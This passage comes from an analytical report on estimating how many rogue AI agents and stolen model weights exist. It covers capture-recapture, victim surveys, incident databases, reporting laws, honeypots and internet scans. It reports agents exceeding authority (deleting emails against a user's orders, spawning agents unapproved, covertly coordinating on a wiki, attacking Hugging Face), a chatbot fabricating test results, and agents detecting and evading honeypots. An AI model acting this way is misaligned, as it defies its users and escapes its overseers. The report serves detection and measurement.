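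News reports can't replace the missing overlap. Several list the same sites, but the journalists relied on many of the same investigators, so their agreement mostly reflects shared sources.

The 30 sites therefore can't be used to estimate the total. They aren't quite a firm minimum either, because some of the volunteers' finds lacked independent confirmation.

### Records that would allow an estimate

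The most useful change would take almost no extra effort, because investigators could simply record every site they find, including those already known. The Nottingham review recommends the same change for the Home Office, whose system merges repeat referrals of one person into a single record and so loses the overlap that the method needs. The volunteers' chat logs may still contain some repeat finds, because people sometimes post a site before learning that someone else has already reported it.

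Teams should also record who found each site, when, and whether a tip, a published phrase or a separate search led them there. Analysts could then leave out finds that depended on another team's work. Similarly, Jones and colleagues recommend collecting referral sources and dates for drug users, so that analysts can remove people who were passed from one list to another. Analysts would also need to know when the agents were active, to check that both lists cover the same period.

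If each of the six teams of investigators behind Reuters' figures had kept a full list, a found site could have appeared on any of 63 combinations of lists, far too many for a log-linear model of 30 sites. It would be better to count how many teams found each site and use Chao's formula, provided that the teams had worked separately.

Lists are most likely to be independent if people made them in different ways. Two teams that both search the web for odd phrases will miss many of the same sites, even if they never speak to each other. A developer's logs, by contrast, can show where its agents sent messages even if no search engine has indexed the page. Suppose OpenAI listed 50 outside sites from its own logs, and outsiders had independently found 30 sites, including 20 of those 50. The outsiders' detection probability would be 40%, and the estimated total would be 30 / 0.4, or 75 sites. OpenAI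 would have to make its list before looking at theirs, because searching its logs for sites they had already published would inflate the overlap. The estimate would also cover only OpenAI's agents, so the outsiders would first have to remove any sites used by other companies' agents.

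## Surveys, incident reports and the dark figure

For a long time criminologists had only one list of crimes, the police records, and no second list to check for overlap. So they surveyed the public about what had happened to them. Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, described the dark figure as events that count as crimes by some criterion but don't appear in the official statistics. The dark figure for AI would be the thefts of model weights and the unauthorised agent actions that no company, regulator or database has recorded.

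### Asking the victims

A victim survey asks a random sample of people which crimes they have suffered and whether anyone told the police. The share that reached the police is the reporting rate, and the remainder is the dark figure. *Surveys of Population Samples for Estimating Crime Incidence* (Biderman, 1967) describes early American attempts: a national survey and studies of three cities for a presidential commission. The main difficulty was that people were seldom victims, and often didn't find the crime very memorable when they were.

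The American survey that began in 1973 used a large sample and short recall periods. In the design the Office of Justice Programs describes, interviewers spoke to nearly 132,000 people twice a year for three years, asking only about the previous six months.

American households suffered 13,069,560 property crimes in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025), and about 30% of these were reported to the police. That leaves a dark figure of roughly 9.1 million unreported crimes. The reporting rate was 75% for car theft, 41% for burglary and trespassing, and 25% for other theft. Insurers usually want a police report before they pay for a stolen car, which probably explains much of the difference. An estimate based only on police records would overstate the share of thefts that involve cars.

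Reporting rates can also change. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates that property crime recorded by police fell by 12.4% from 2024 to 2025. If the number of crimes had stayed the same, a fall in the reporting rate from 30% to about 26% would have produced the same drop. For violent crime, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' survey report *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (2025) shows reported and total crime following similar trends, so police records are a fair guide to whether it is rising or falling. Nobody has a comparable survey for AI incidents.

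A survey also counts only the crimes its questions cover. The American property figures leave out computer intrusion. The UK's Office for National Statistics added questions on computer misuse to its survey of England and Wales, and estimated 2.0 million offences for the first full year of answers, to September 2016. Its earlier totals had left out such offences. Even with these questions, the survey misses victims who never noticed the offence, such as people whose computers have been added to a botnet. A developer could likewise fail to notice that somebody had copied its model's weights.

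### Why surveys fail for rare events

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, examined how researchers estimate national losses from cybercrime. The usual formula adds up the losses that respondents report and scales the sum up to the whole population:

estimated loss = (population / sample size) × sum of reported losses.

If a survey samples 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One person who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the estimate. False claims don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Florêncio and Herley found that in most of the surveys they examined, a few very large answers, sometimes only one or two, made up the majority of the estimate. They concluded in their slides on the work that they have "no faith in any of these estimates".

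Surveys that ask whether an event has happened pick up false alarms, as a model host's automatic checks do. Suppose one firm in 10,000 has had a stolen model running on its servers, and one respondent in 1,000 wrongly believes this has happened. The survey would then estimate about 11 times the true number of affected firms, however large its sample. Surveys of car theft don't have this problem, because car theft is more common and people rarely think wrongly that their car was stolen.

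### Multipliers and acquaintances

The multiplier method again divides a count by a detection probability, but takes the probability from a survey of the hidden population. If *M* members appear in an official record, and the survey finds that a share *p* of all members do, the total is

*N* = *M* / *p*.

Suppose a regulator has received 30 reports of agents breaking into outside systems, and a survey of the owners of such systems finds that 15% of break-ins led to a report. Dividing 30 by 0.15 gives an estimate of 200 break-ins. The survey must be as likely to reach unreported break-ins as reported ones, which is the same independence that capture-recapture requires.

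The network scale-up method doesn't need to reach members of the hidden population at all. It asks ordinary people how many members they know. If respondent *i* knows *d*ᵢ people, of whom *m*ᵢ belong to the hidden group, and the whole population is *T*, then

*N* = *T* × (sum of *m*ᵢ) / (sum of *d*ᵢ).

Suppose 1,000 respondents in a country of 10 million know 300 people each, and between them report knowing 60 members of the group. Sixty out of 300,000 acquaintances is 0.02%, so the estimate is 2,000 people. Hardly anyone can say how many people they know, so researchers work it out by asking how many they know in groups of known size. Someone who knows three nurses, where one person in 100 is a nurse, probably knows about 300 people. The estimate will be too low if members hide their membership from their friends. If respondents knew about only half of the members among their acquaintances,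 the real number would be about 4,000.

Researchers could adapt this approach to staff at AI companies, but the unit would have to change, because they want to count incidents rather than people. Half a company may know about one spectacular break-in. Each report therefore has to count for less when more people know about the incident. If researchers survey *s* of a company's *S* employees, and *k* employees know about a given incident, each report of it counts as 1 / *k*:

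number of incidents = (*S* / *s*) × sum of 1 / *k* over all reports.

If 500 of 5,000 employees are surveyed and they make 40 reports, all 5,000 would be expected to make 400. If 20 people know about each incident, dividing 400 by 20 gives an estimate of 20 incidents. This method might work for agents that delete files or exceed their permissions, because many engineers are likely to see those incidents.

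Surveying a sample of employees would work badly for counting thefts of model weights. A company would probably restrict knowledge of a theft to a small circle, and if only three people know, there is a 73% chance that a sample of one employee in ten includes none of them. One mistaken report of a theft that two people supposedly know about would add five thefts to the estimate. It is also hard to promise anonymity to someone when only three people could have given the answer. The survey would also miss any theft that nobody at the company had noticed.

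### The 698 incidents

Researchers have mostly used complaints that people choose to publish, rather than random samples. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, collected posts from the social network X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They looked for cases in which an AI system pursued aims its user or developer didn't want, concealed what it was doing, or both. Each post had to mention AI and some sign of trouble or surprise, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation.

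| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick check by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored the posts. On 52 test posts, its agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. But the researchers had picked the test posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the test doesn't show how often the model wrongly accepts an ordinary irrelevant post. If it accepted one in 500 of these, about 370 of the 895 reports would be false.

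The total also depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182. The scoring guide allows a 5 when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the credibility is in some doubt.

To merge duplicates, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then posts about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, and finally checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. They acknowledge that this could have merged separate incidents or left some duplicates. They also can't rule out that some screenshots were faked.

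Not all of these 698 cases involve a rogue agent. An agent that deleted hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop clearly exceeded its authority. A chatbot that invented test results was dishonest, but it may have taken no unauthorised action. In the two examples listed under "self-replication", agents started other agents without approval, but neither involved a model copying its own weights.

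Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher, because professionals may be unable to publish their employer's transcripts and other users may not recognise what they have seen. The researchers also have no count of all the interactions in which something could have gone wrong, so the 698 incidents could represent a common fault in a little-used product or a very rare fault in a popular one.

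The increase over time is more informative than the total, though still ambiguous. The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts passing the first check rose only 1.7-fold, so growth in general discussion can't explain the whole increase. But several new agent products came out in the same months, and the researchers acknowledge that wider use or better documentation by users could also have produced the rise.

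The centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the AI Security Institute. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) ("Report: 1,664 AI loss-of-control incidents recorded in 2026, July up 93.76% on June") gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a jump that large. However, the Hugging Face attack became public in July, and news of it may have made people more likely to post about their own rogue agents. According to Eastern Eye (2026), most of this year's cases came from software developers, so the figures are weak evidence about agents in hospitals or government offices. The observatory's 2026 total probably also includes some of the original 698, so adding the two would count those cases twice.

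### One event, several entries

Databases built from news reports cover more kinds of harm but miss most of these incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, added 148 incident IDs from May to July 2026. The observatory logged 464 incidents in June and July alone.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a much larger monitor. It lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards drawn from news articles, and the OECD labels the descriptions as AI-generated. At least three entries concern the German wiki, where the earliest known agent activity dates from 24 May 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* gives the start as May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts it in spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate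 Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no start date and treats the wiki incident and the Hugging Face attack as one event.

The wrong dates do more harm than the duplication. A program that merged entries about similar events in the same month would not merge the first two, and a chart of incidents by year would show agents taking over a wiki in 2023 and again in 2024.

Other entries lead to an undercount because they combine many incidents. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers a study of 698 incidents in one entry, and the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers the observatory's July cases in another. The monitor can therefore have three entries for one event but only two for about a thousand. It is useful for finding news coverage, but its number of entries is neither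 a lower nor an upper bound on the number of incidents.

### Three million company agents

The largest figure in circulation comes from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents. The company announced that large American and British firms had deployed three million agents and that about 1.5 million of them were at risk of "going rogue". According to IT Brief UK, it had commissioned a survey of 750 senior technology staff, 500 in the United States and 250 in the UK.

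CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) explains the calculation. Respondents' firms had an average of 36.9 agents. Gravitee multiplied this by government estimates of the number of firms with at least 250 employees, 77,000 American and 8,250 British:

36.9 × 85,250 ≈ 3.15 million.

The figure of 77,000 American firms with at least 250 employees looks too high. Apollo's *2.3 million firms in the US with more than 5 employees* (2024) lists 19,688 firms with 500 or more employees and 88,023 with 100 to 499, using 2021 census figures. The total would reach 77,000 only if about 65% of the second group had at least 250 employees, but small firms are far more numerous than large ones. If the number of firms falls with size at a steady proportional rate, about 41,000 have more than 250 employees. With that number, Gravitee's average would give 1.8 million agents.

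A single wrong answer could distort the average, for the reason Florêncio and Herley gave. Each respondent stands for about 114 firms, so someone who typed 5,000 instead of 50 would add more than 560,000 agents to the total. Even honest respondents might not know the answer. Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group told CSO Online that many organisations have no idea how many agents they run. Jitterbit (2026), another software vendor, surveyed more than 1,500 decision-makers on three continents and reported an average of 28 agents. Using that average with the lower number of firms reduces the total to about 1.4 million.

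Gravitee repeated the survey and, in June, announced a total of 7.2 million agents alongside a new product for managing them. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the figure as 7,239,650 and describes it as the number respondents reported. It is almost certainly another multiplication of an average per firm by a number of firms. The British part, given in *Gravitee launches Gamma as UK AI agents top 713,130* (Mitchell, 2026), is exactly 86.44 agents for each of 8,250 firms, and the rest is exactly 84.76 for each of 77,000. At those averages, the 750 respondents would have reported about 64,000 agents.

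The 1.5 million are agents that firms don't actively monitor or secure, and an unmonitored agent may be doing exactly what its operator wants. The unmonitored share is also uncertain, because Gravitee's press release puts it at 47% and CSO Online at 53%. Gravitee also counts incorrect decisions as going rogue, which would include almost any software with a fault, so none of this measures rogue agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked a more relevant question about unsanctioned agents, meaning those that nobody in charge had approved. It found that 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 of them, a range too wide to support a total.

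### What companies must report

Legal reporting duties could produce better counts because they apply to the companies that hold the logs. The three most important sets of rules differ on whether companies must report a theft of model weights that harms nobody.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach | Reportable if death or bodily injury results | Closely follows California |
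| Loss of control | Reportable if it leads to a serious breach or serious harm | Reportable if death or bodily injury results | Closely follows California |
| Deadline | 5 days for breaches, 2 to 15 days for other incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
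| Published totals | None required | Yearly, anonymised, from 2027 | Yearly report, after the law takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use it to meet their duties under the AI Act. It explicitly covers a model that exfiltrates its own weights. Of the three, it is the most likely to produce a report of a theft that has not yet injured anyone, but the public may never learn how many reports the AI Office receives.

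California has a further category, which doesn't require an injury, for a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were taking a hacking test, but nobody had designed it to make them deceive OpenAI. As of early December 2026, neither state had published a yearly total. A zero for stolen weights in California's total will mean only that no company reported a theft that led to injury. Any number of other thefts could go uncounted.

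Incident reports may also arrive too late. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that an emergency response may need information within hours or even minutes, much sooner than the EU's shortest deadline requires. The observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

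Such duties can yield usable counts, as they do for notifiable diseases. In England, a doctor who suspects measles must notify the authorities within three days, or by telephone within 24 hours if the case is urgent, even if the patient has not come to serious harm. The UK Health Security Agency publishes the totals every week. Laboratories separately report the infections they identify, which provides a second list to check the doctors' reports against. Doctors also have little reason to hide a case of measles, whereas an AI company that reports a rogue agent is reporting on itself.

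AI regulators could get an independent check by inspecting logs. Suppose an inspector draws 200 agent runs at random from those a company's own monitoring has flagged, and finds 40 that the company should have reported. If the company reported ten of them, its reporting rate for flagged runs is about 25%, and the regulator could multiply the number of reports from that company by four. Inspecting logs avoids the errors that arise when survey respondents forget or exaggerate. The inspector would still miss runs that the monitoring failed to flag and any agents running on stolen weights.

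## Traps, network monitoring and internet scans

Surveys and incident reports cover only the agents that somebody has noticed. Researchers can search for the others without help from AI companies or victims. They can set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders and record what they do, or run network telescopes, which record traffic sent to unused internet addresses. Some of the visitors recorded this way may be agents. Researchers can also scan the internet by contacting every public address to see which machines answer. Some of those machines may be running a model.

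### Random probes and network telescopes

No computer uses a network telescope's addresses, so hardly anyone has a good reason to contact them. Much of the traffic to them comes from programs that try addresses at random.

IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses. If a telescope holds a share *f* of them, a source that sends *n* random probes will hit it at least once with probability

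1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

A network telescope with 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses, or nearly 17 million, has about a 98% chance of detecting a source that sends 1,000 random probes (1 − (255/256)^1000), but only a 32% chance if the source sends 100. Many attack programs send far more, and *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners* (2023) notes that large telescopes can detect even moderately paced scans within seconds.

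It is harder to estimate a population from a telescope's log, because the number of probes each machine sends is usually unknown. *Hunting in the Dark* (Gao, Collins and colleagues, 2025) studied Crackonosh, malware that mines cryptocurrency on gaming PCs and finds other infected machines by probing about ten random addresses a second. In September 2022, a telescope of 1,024 addresses recorded about 2,100 infected addresses a day. A machine that probes at that rate all day has a 19% chance of hitting a telescope that small, which suggests about 11,000 infected machines in total. But the following month, a telescope with millions of addresses recorded about 90,000 infected addresses a day. The estimate of 11,000 was probably too low because most of the PCs were on for only part of the day and sent far fewer probes. The larger telescope recorded only about 6,000 addresses that were active around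 the clock.

The larger telescope could also detect some addresses shared by more than one machine. Most of the addresses that were active all day sent probes at one of two rates, about 12 or 23 a second. Gao and colleagues think each of the faster addresses was probably two infected machines behind one home router. By February 2025 the daily count had fallen to about 26,000 addresses. The telescope and the malware's probing rate had stayed much the same, so this is good evidence of a real decline.

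The formula stops working when a source chooses its targets. *Darknet-Based Inference of Internet Worm Temporal Characteristics* (2010) adapts it for malware that prefers nearby addresses. If a share *a* of the probes goes to nearby addresses, only the rest can hit the telescope, so (1 − *a*) × *f* replaces *f*. With *a* at 70%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 probes hits the telescope falls from 98% to 69%. If the source chooses every target, its probes may never hit the telescope, however many it sends.

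Most rogue agents seem to belong in this last group. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted something from one company, and those that used the German wiki wanted somewhere to write, so neither had much reason to contact unused addresses. An agent that tried random addresses in search of exposed computers could reach a telescope. But a telescope doesn't reply, so it would usually record only an opening packet, which looks the same whether an agent or an ordinary program sent it.

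IPv6, the newer addressing system, has too many addresses for anyone to try them all. *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) explains that scanners have to pick likely targets instead, and that an IPv6 telescope has to imitate an active network to attract scanners. This makes the telescope something like a honeypot.

### Palisade's honeypot for agents

A honeypot can distinguish between visitors better than a network telescope because it responds to them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that the AI safety organisation Palisade Research built to find AI hacking agents. It imitates a poorly protected server that accepts remote logins, and it ran on ten internet addresses in several countries.

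Most visitors to such a server are ordinary bots, which run through a fixed list of passwords and commands. To tell agents from bots, the researchers hid instructions in the text the server displays. Ordinary bots ignore these instructions, but a language model may follow them. A person could follow them too, so the researchers also measured how fast visitors replied. In trials, their own agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Reply speed alone can't identify an agent, because most bots also reply within 1.7 seconds.

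A visitor counts as a potential agent if it follows the hidden instructions, and as a confirmed agent if it also replies quickly. After about three months, the honeypot had logged 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, Palisade Research's account of slightly earlier data, reports one confirmed agent and estimates that AI agents made about 0.0001% of the attacks. The latest published count is on the project's dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, and runs to December 2025. It shows 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones.

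These are counts of attempts, not attackers. A single address made 156,368 of the attempts. The 14 potential agents came from only seven addresses, and six of the 14 came from two neighbouring addresses, so there could be even fewer separate agents or operators.

It is also odd that the honeypot found only six more potential agents over most of a year, while agents were becoming far more common. One reason may be lower traffic, as attempts fell from about 2.7 million a month to under a million. The test has probably also become weaker. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) says that developers increasingly train and build models and harnesses to resist instructions hidden in what they read. Palisade's system classifies an agent that ignores its hidden instructions as an ordinary bot. The speed limit may be out of date too, because it came from tests with GPT-4o, and a newer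 model that reasons at length before each step could reply as slowly as a person.

Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their honeypot records only a narrow slice of attacks, and that agents aimed at better-protected targets might never visit it. The 0.0001% is the share of attempts on one kind of decoy that came from agents that followed hidden instructions, so it can't be scaled up to the whole internet.

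### Eight million visits and 8,000 false agents

At an error rate of 0.1%, the hidden-instruction test would wrongly flag about 8,000 of eight million visits as agents. Palisade's eight potential agents can be mostly real only if the test wrongly flags fewer than about one visit in two million. That rate is believable for ordinary bots, because a fixed program can hardly carry out an instruction that its author never anticipated. People who play along are a likelier source of error. In one session the visitor obeyed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought the visitor was probably human.

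A second test reduces false alarms only if it rejects visitors that wrongly passed the first. If two tests each wrongly accept 0.1% of visits and their errors are unrelated, only about one visit in a million will wrongly pass both, or about eight in eight million. But if ordinary bots caused the first test's errors, the speed test would have removed hardly any of them, because bots respond as quickly as agents.

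Epidemiologists face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, and they subtract the expected false alarms. If *N* visits produce *F* flags, and the test flags a share *d* of agent visits and a share *e* of all others, the number of agent visits is

*A* = (*F* − *e* × *N*) / (*d* − *e*).

If a honeypot flags 8,200 of eight million visits and detects 80% of agents, the estimated number of agent visits depends heavily on how often it flags other visits by mistake. If that error rate is 0.1%, the estimate is 250 agent visits. At 0.09% it is about 1,250, and at 0.1025% there may be no agent visits at all. Researchers would have to know the error rate to within a few visits per 100,000, and it could change whenever a new bot became popular.

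A honeypot that attracts few other visitors avoids much of this difficulty. With 8,000 visits instead of 8 million, the same 0.1% error rate produces eight false alarms, which an analyst could check by hand.

### Exposed model servers

Internet scans look for machines that could be running agents' models. Most of the published figures concern Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama answers only requests from the same machine and doesn't require a login. If an owner opens it to the internet without adding protection, anyone can use its models.

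The best-known survey is *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. It found 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. This is a cumulative total, not the number online at any one time. 36% of the hosts appeared only once, while about 23,000 persistent hosts accounted for most of the observations. More than half of the hosts were on the networks of telecoms companies, including home internet providers, so changing addresses may have inflated the total.

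Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, also measured the live population by scanning every IPv4 address daily for a year. They counted an address as exposed if it gave the expected Ollama response on the program's standard port, the numbered channel where it normally receives connections. They found 152,137 exposed addresses over the year, but an average of only 13,254 per day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and half appeared on five days or fewer.

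Newer scans give lower figures. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports servers that anyone could use without a login. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* ("Open Ollama servers often carry strangers' traces", 2026) covers a scan by the security company Rapid7.

| Scan | Period | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 |
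| Xu and colleagues, whole study | Year to 13 February 2026 | 152,137 |
| Xu and colleagues, last day | 13 February 2026 | 16,059 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Rapid7, reported by KIberblick | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The drop in the table's counts during 2026 doesn't show that the number of exposed servers halved, because the scanners used different definitions and probably reached different parts of the internet. Even the two counts from February disagree by almost a quarter. Over a similar period, Censys found that the number of servers exposing AI software of any kind rose from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026 (Hinton 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*). But more than 40% of the later total were running n8n, a program for automating office tasks, so this isn't a count of models either.

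All of these scans miss servers that don't respond to unknown computers. If a firewall discards the scanner's request, the address looks unused. If a server asks for a login, the scanner can detect it but usually can't tell that it runs a model. Xu and colleagues scanned one port, over IPv4 only, from one location, so they would also have missed Ollama servers on other ports. A server may also be reachable only through IPv6 or through a relay on another machine, and KIberblick advises owners to check for these separately. Most private deployments are probably hidden in at least one of these ways, and someone who had stolen a valuable model would have a strong reason to hide it.

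The exposed servers are therefore poor evidence about unsanctioned copies. The three most common model families in the SentinelLABS survey were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all openly released by their developers. Rapid7 found 1,190 servers that listed models called "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" or "claude-3-opus", whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic have never released. According to KIberblick, these were probably renamed small models, and identifying what a server really runs takes other methods. A count based on names would have treated all 1,190 servers as holding stolen copies. A listed model may not be on the machine at all, because 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud.

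Exposed servers may matter more as places where models can be stolen. LeakIX found some that held companies' own adapted models, which a visitor could copy. Ollama doesn't log requests by default, so the owner might have no record that an unsanctioned copy existed. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of its 7,675 servers (55%). These were mostly unfamiliar entries in the list of models, which show that strangers had used the servers but not that anyone had copied weights from them.

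### More honeypots?

*We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, an essay from an online forum on AI risk, argues that testing models before release isn't enough, because tests can't show whether a rogue agent is already at large. To limit false alarms, it proposes decoys that offer things a rogue agent would value but most people and businesses would not, such as computing power sold without identity checks. It also recommends starting early, while agents are rare, to establish a baseline, and building increasingly subtle decoys. If only the crudest decoys attracted visitors, the agents at large would probably be fairly unsophisticated.

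Where decoys are placed matters more than how many there are. An agent that probes 1,000 random internet addresses has about one chance in 430,000 of hitting one of ten decoys. With 10,000 decoys, the chance would still be only about 0.2%. But if researchers placed 160 decoys among 16,000 exposed model servers, an agent that tried 100 of those servers at random would have a 63% chance of hitting at least one decoy.

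Some companies already run decoy model servers. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports on 14 that the security company Vectoral launched in late October. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests were only for information about what was on the server, and researchers' own scans for exposed servers would add to these. Only 6% of the addresses were used to request generated output from a model. One client sent the same arithmetic question 6,408 times, so the number of requests is a poor measure of the number of visitors.

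Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers have hijacked exposed models to run agents against other organisations. If they hijacked a decoy model server, it would, unlike other decoys, receive the requests that the agents send to their model. The decoy's owner could count separate runs from the text of those requests, as a commercial model host could. The decoy would have to give convincing answers to keep the agents there, and those answers might help the attack.

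The essay raises the main objection, which is that a very capable agent might recognise the decoys or not need what they offer. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which one hacking agent could already identify open-source honeypots correctly in 97% of cases when its prompt listed signs to look for, and in 19% without that list. If the agent left every decoy it recognised before doing anything distinctive, the decoys would catch 81% of its visits without the list and 3% with it. A population of such agents could then seem to shrink by a factor of 27 because operators had added the list to their prompts.

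Other research, by the security companies Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity, found that AI models often fall for decoys, as Chee (2026) reports in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. The two findings are compatible, since ordinary agents may not be looking for decoys. Developers can measure how often agents recognise a honeypot before relying on it. *Honeyval* (2026), for instance, tests decoy websites against hacking agents that may report a suspected honeypot and leave.

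Pasquini and colleagues' own decoys require a visitor to supply some information, such as a written explanation of a change, before it can get what it came for, rather than relying on hidden instructions. The researchers used these answers to identify which of 15 models was behind an agent, and were right about 90% of the time. The writing was still informative when they had told agents to give a false name. But all the visitors in these tests were agents, so the tests didn't measure how often the method would mistake a person or an ordinary bot for an agent. Recognising a model also doesn't show how many agents are using it.

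Commenters on the essay disagreed about secrecy. Some argued that describing a honeypot in public defeats its purpose, because the description may end up in the training data of the models it is meant to catch. One reply suggested publishing whether a decoy had received visitors without revealing where it was or how it worked. That seems a sensible compromise for an alarm, but it is less satisfactory for an estimate, because outsiders couldn't interpret a handful of visits, or none, without knowing the error rate and the chance that an agent would find the decoy.

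There is a good case for more honeypots as early warning, because a single well-documented agent would be valuable. But a hundred honeypots of the same design would do little to improve an estimate of the total number of agents, because they would all miss the same ones.

### Many attacks, few operators

*One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (EconoTimes, October 2026) relays a Reuters investigation of a campaign that began on 25 September. One operator's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mainly online stores, and breached sites belonging to more than 100 companies. If every target had reported the attack, the authorities would have received over 1,200 reports about a single operator.

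The number of agents is harder to establish. The security company NorForge counted more than 1,100 projects, which are not the same as the 1,200 websites, on 14 dashboards for the software that coordinated the agents. Successful projects ran for just under 23 hours on average. If the others ran as long, and all the projects were spread evenly over the 24 days before the report, about 44 were running at any moment. Nobody has published how many agents worked on each project. The agents also seem to have been doing what their operator wanted, so they don't add to a count of rogue agents.

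The amount of work done doesn't reveal the number of agents either. In *The Great Escape*, an analysis for the security company Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) points out that a swarm has no fixed size and that its operator can spend more money to finish faster. He quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who described four agents finishing a task in half the time at twice the cost. At that rate, a website break-in that took one agent 24 hours could have taken four agents 12.

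A single agent can also produce a lot of traffic, as the cryptomining agent did with its 100,000 actions. In the hijacking campaign Fadilpašić describes, an agent was recruiting other agents, so the campaign could soon involve many models and machines while still serving one operator.

The OpenAI agents were easy to follow because they stored their work on public websites. According to Fetterman, criminal swarms mostly use purpose-built infrastructure, which removes some of that evidence. A criminal swarm as large as OpenAI's could therefore look much smaller to outside observers.

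A rise in attacks can also have causes other than agents. Rapid7 reported in October that human operators still drove most of the attacks it tracked. A honeypot or a victim's log may not show whether an attacker was a person or an agent, since people also use automated tools.

Investigators have learned more from attackers' mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues note that in another campaign, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the attacker's model and harness from session logs and settings files that the attacker had accidentally exposed. NorForge could count projects because anyone who found the dashboards could view them. If the operator had required a login to view them, investigators would have had to work out from the victims' logs alone which of the 1,200 attacks belonged together.

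## Detecting stolen weights and identifying copies

Decoys and internet scans can find a model only if it does something that outsiders can observe. A stolen weights file may sit unused on a disk, so the theft may be easiest to detect while the thief is copying the file. After that, investigators have to come across the model and recognise it.

### Noticing a theft as it happens

A developer can log every read of the weights file, and can separately log how much data leaves its network and where it goes. Both logs contain a lot of legitimate activity. Servers read the file whenever they start a deployment, and a developer that rents processors in several data centres has to send its weights to each centre. A theft may look like a routine transfer unless somebody checks whether any scheduled job needed the transfer.

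*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 routes by which attackers could steal weights, based on written sources and interviews with 32 experts. The routes range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribed employees, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Many would leave little trace in a network log. For example, carrying a disk out of the building creates no network traffic. Another route is to read an extra, less secure copy of the data, and the developer may not log who reads that copy.

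RAND advises developers to keep weights on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and eventually put physical limits on how much data can leave. These measures are meant to prevent theft, but they also make theft easier to notice, because there are fewer legitimate transfers it could be mistaken for.

The size of the file also helps a developer detect theft. A terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second. The log can also put an upper bound on the number of copies sent. If all the unexplained traffic on a connection came to 100 gigabytes in a year, nobody sent a complete terabyte file over it. The developer would have to allow for compression, since storing each weight at half the precision halves the file. The bound covers only that connection and assumes that attackers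 couldn't alter the log.

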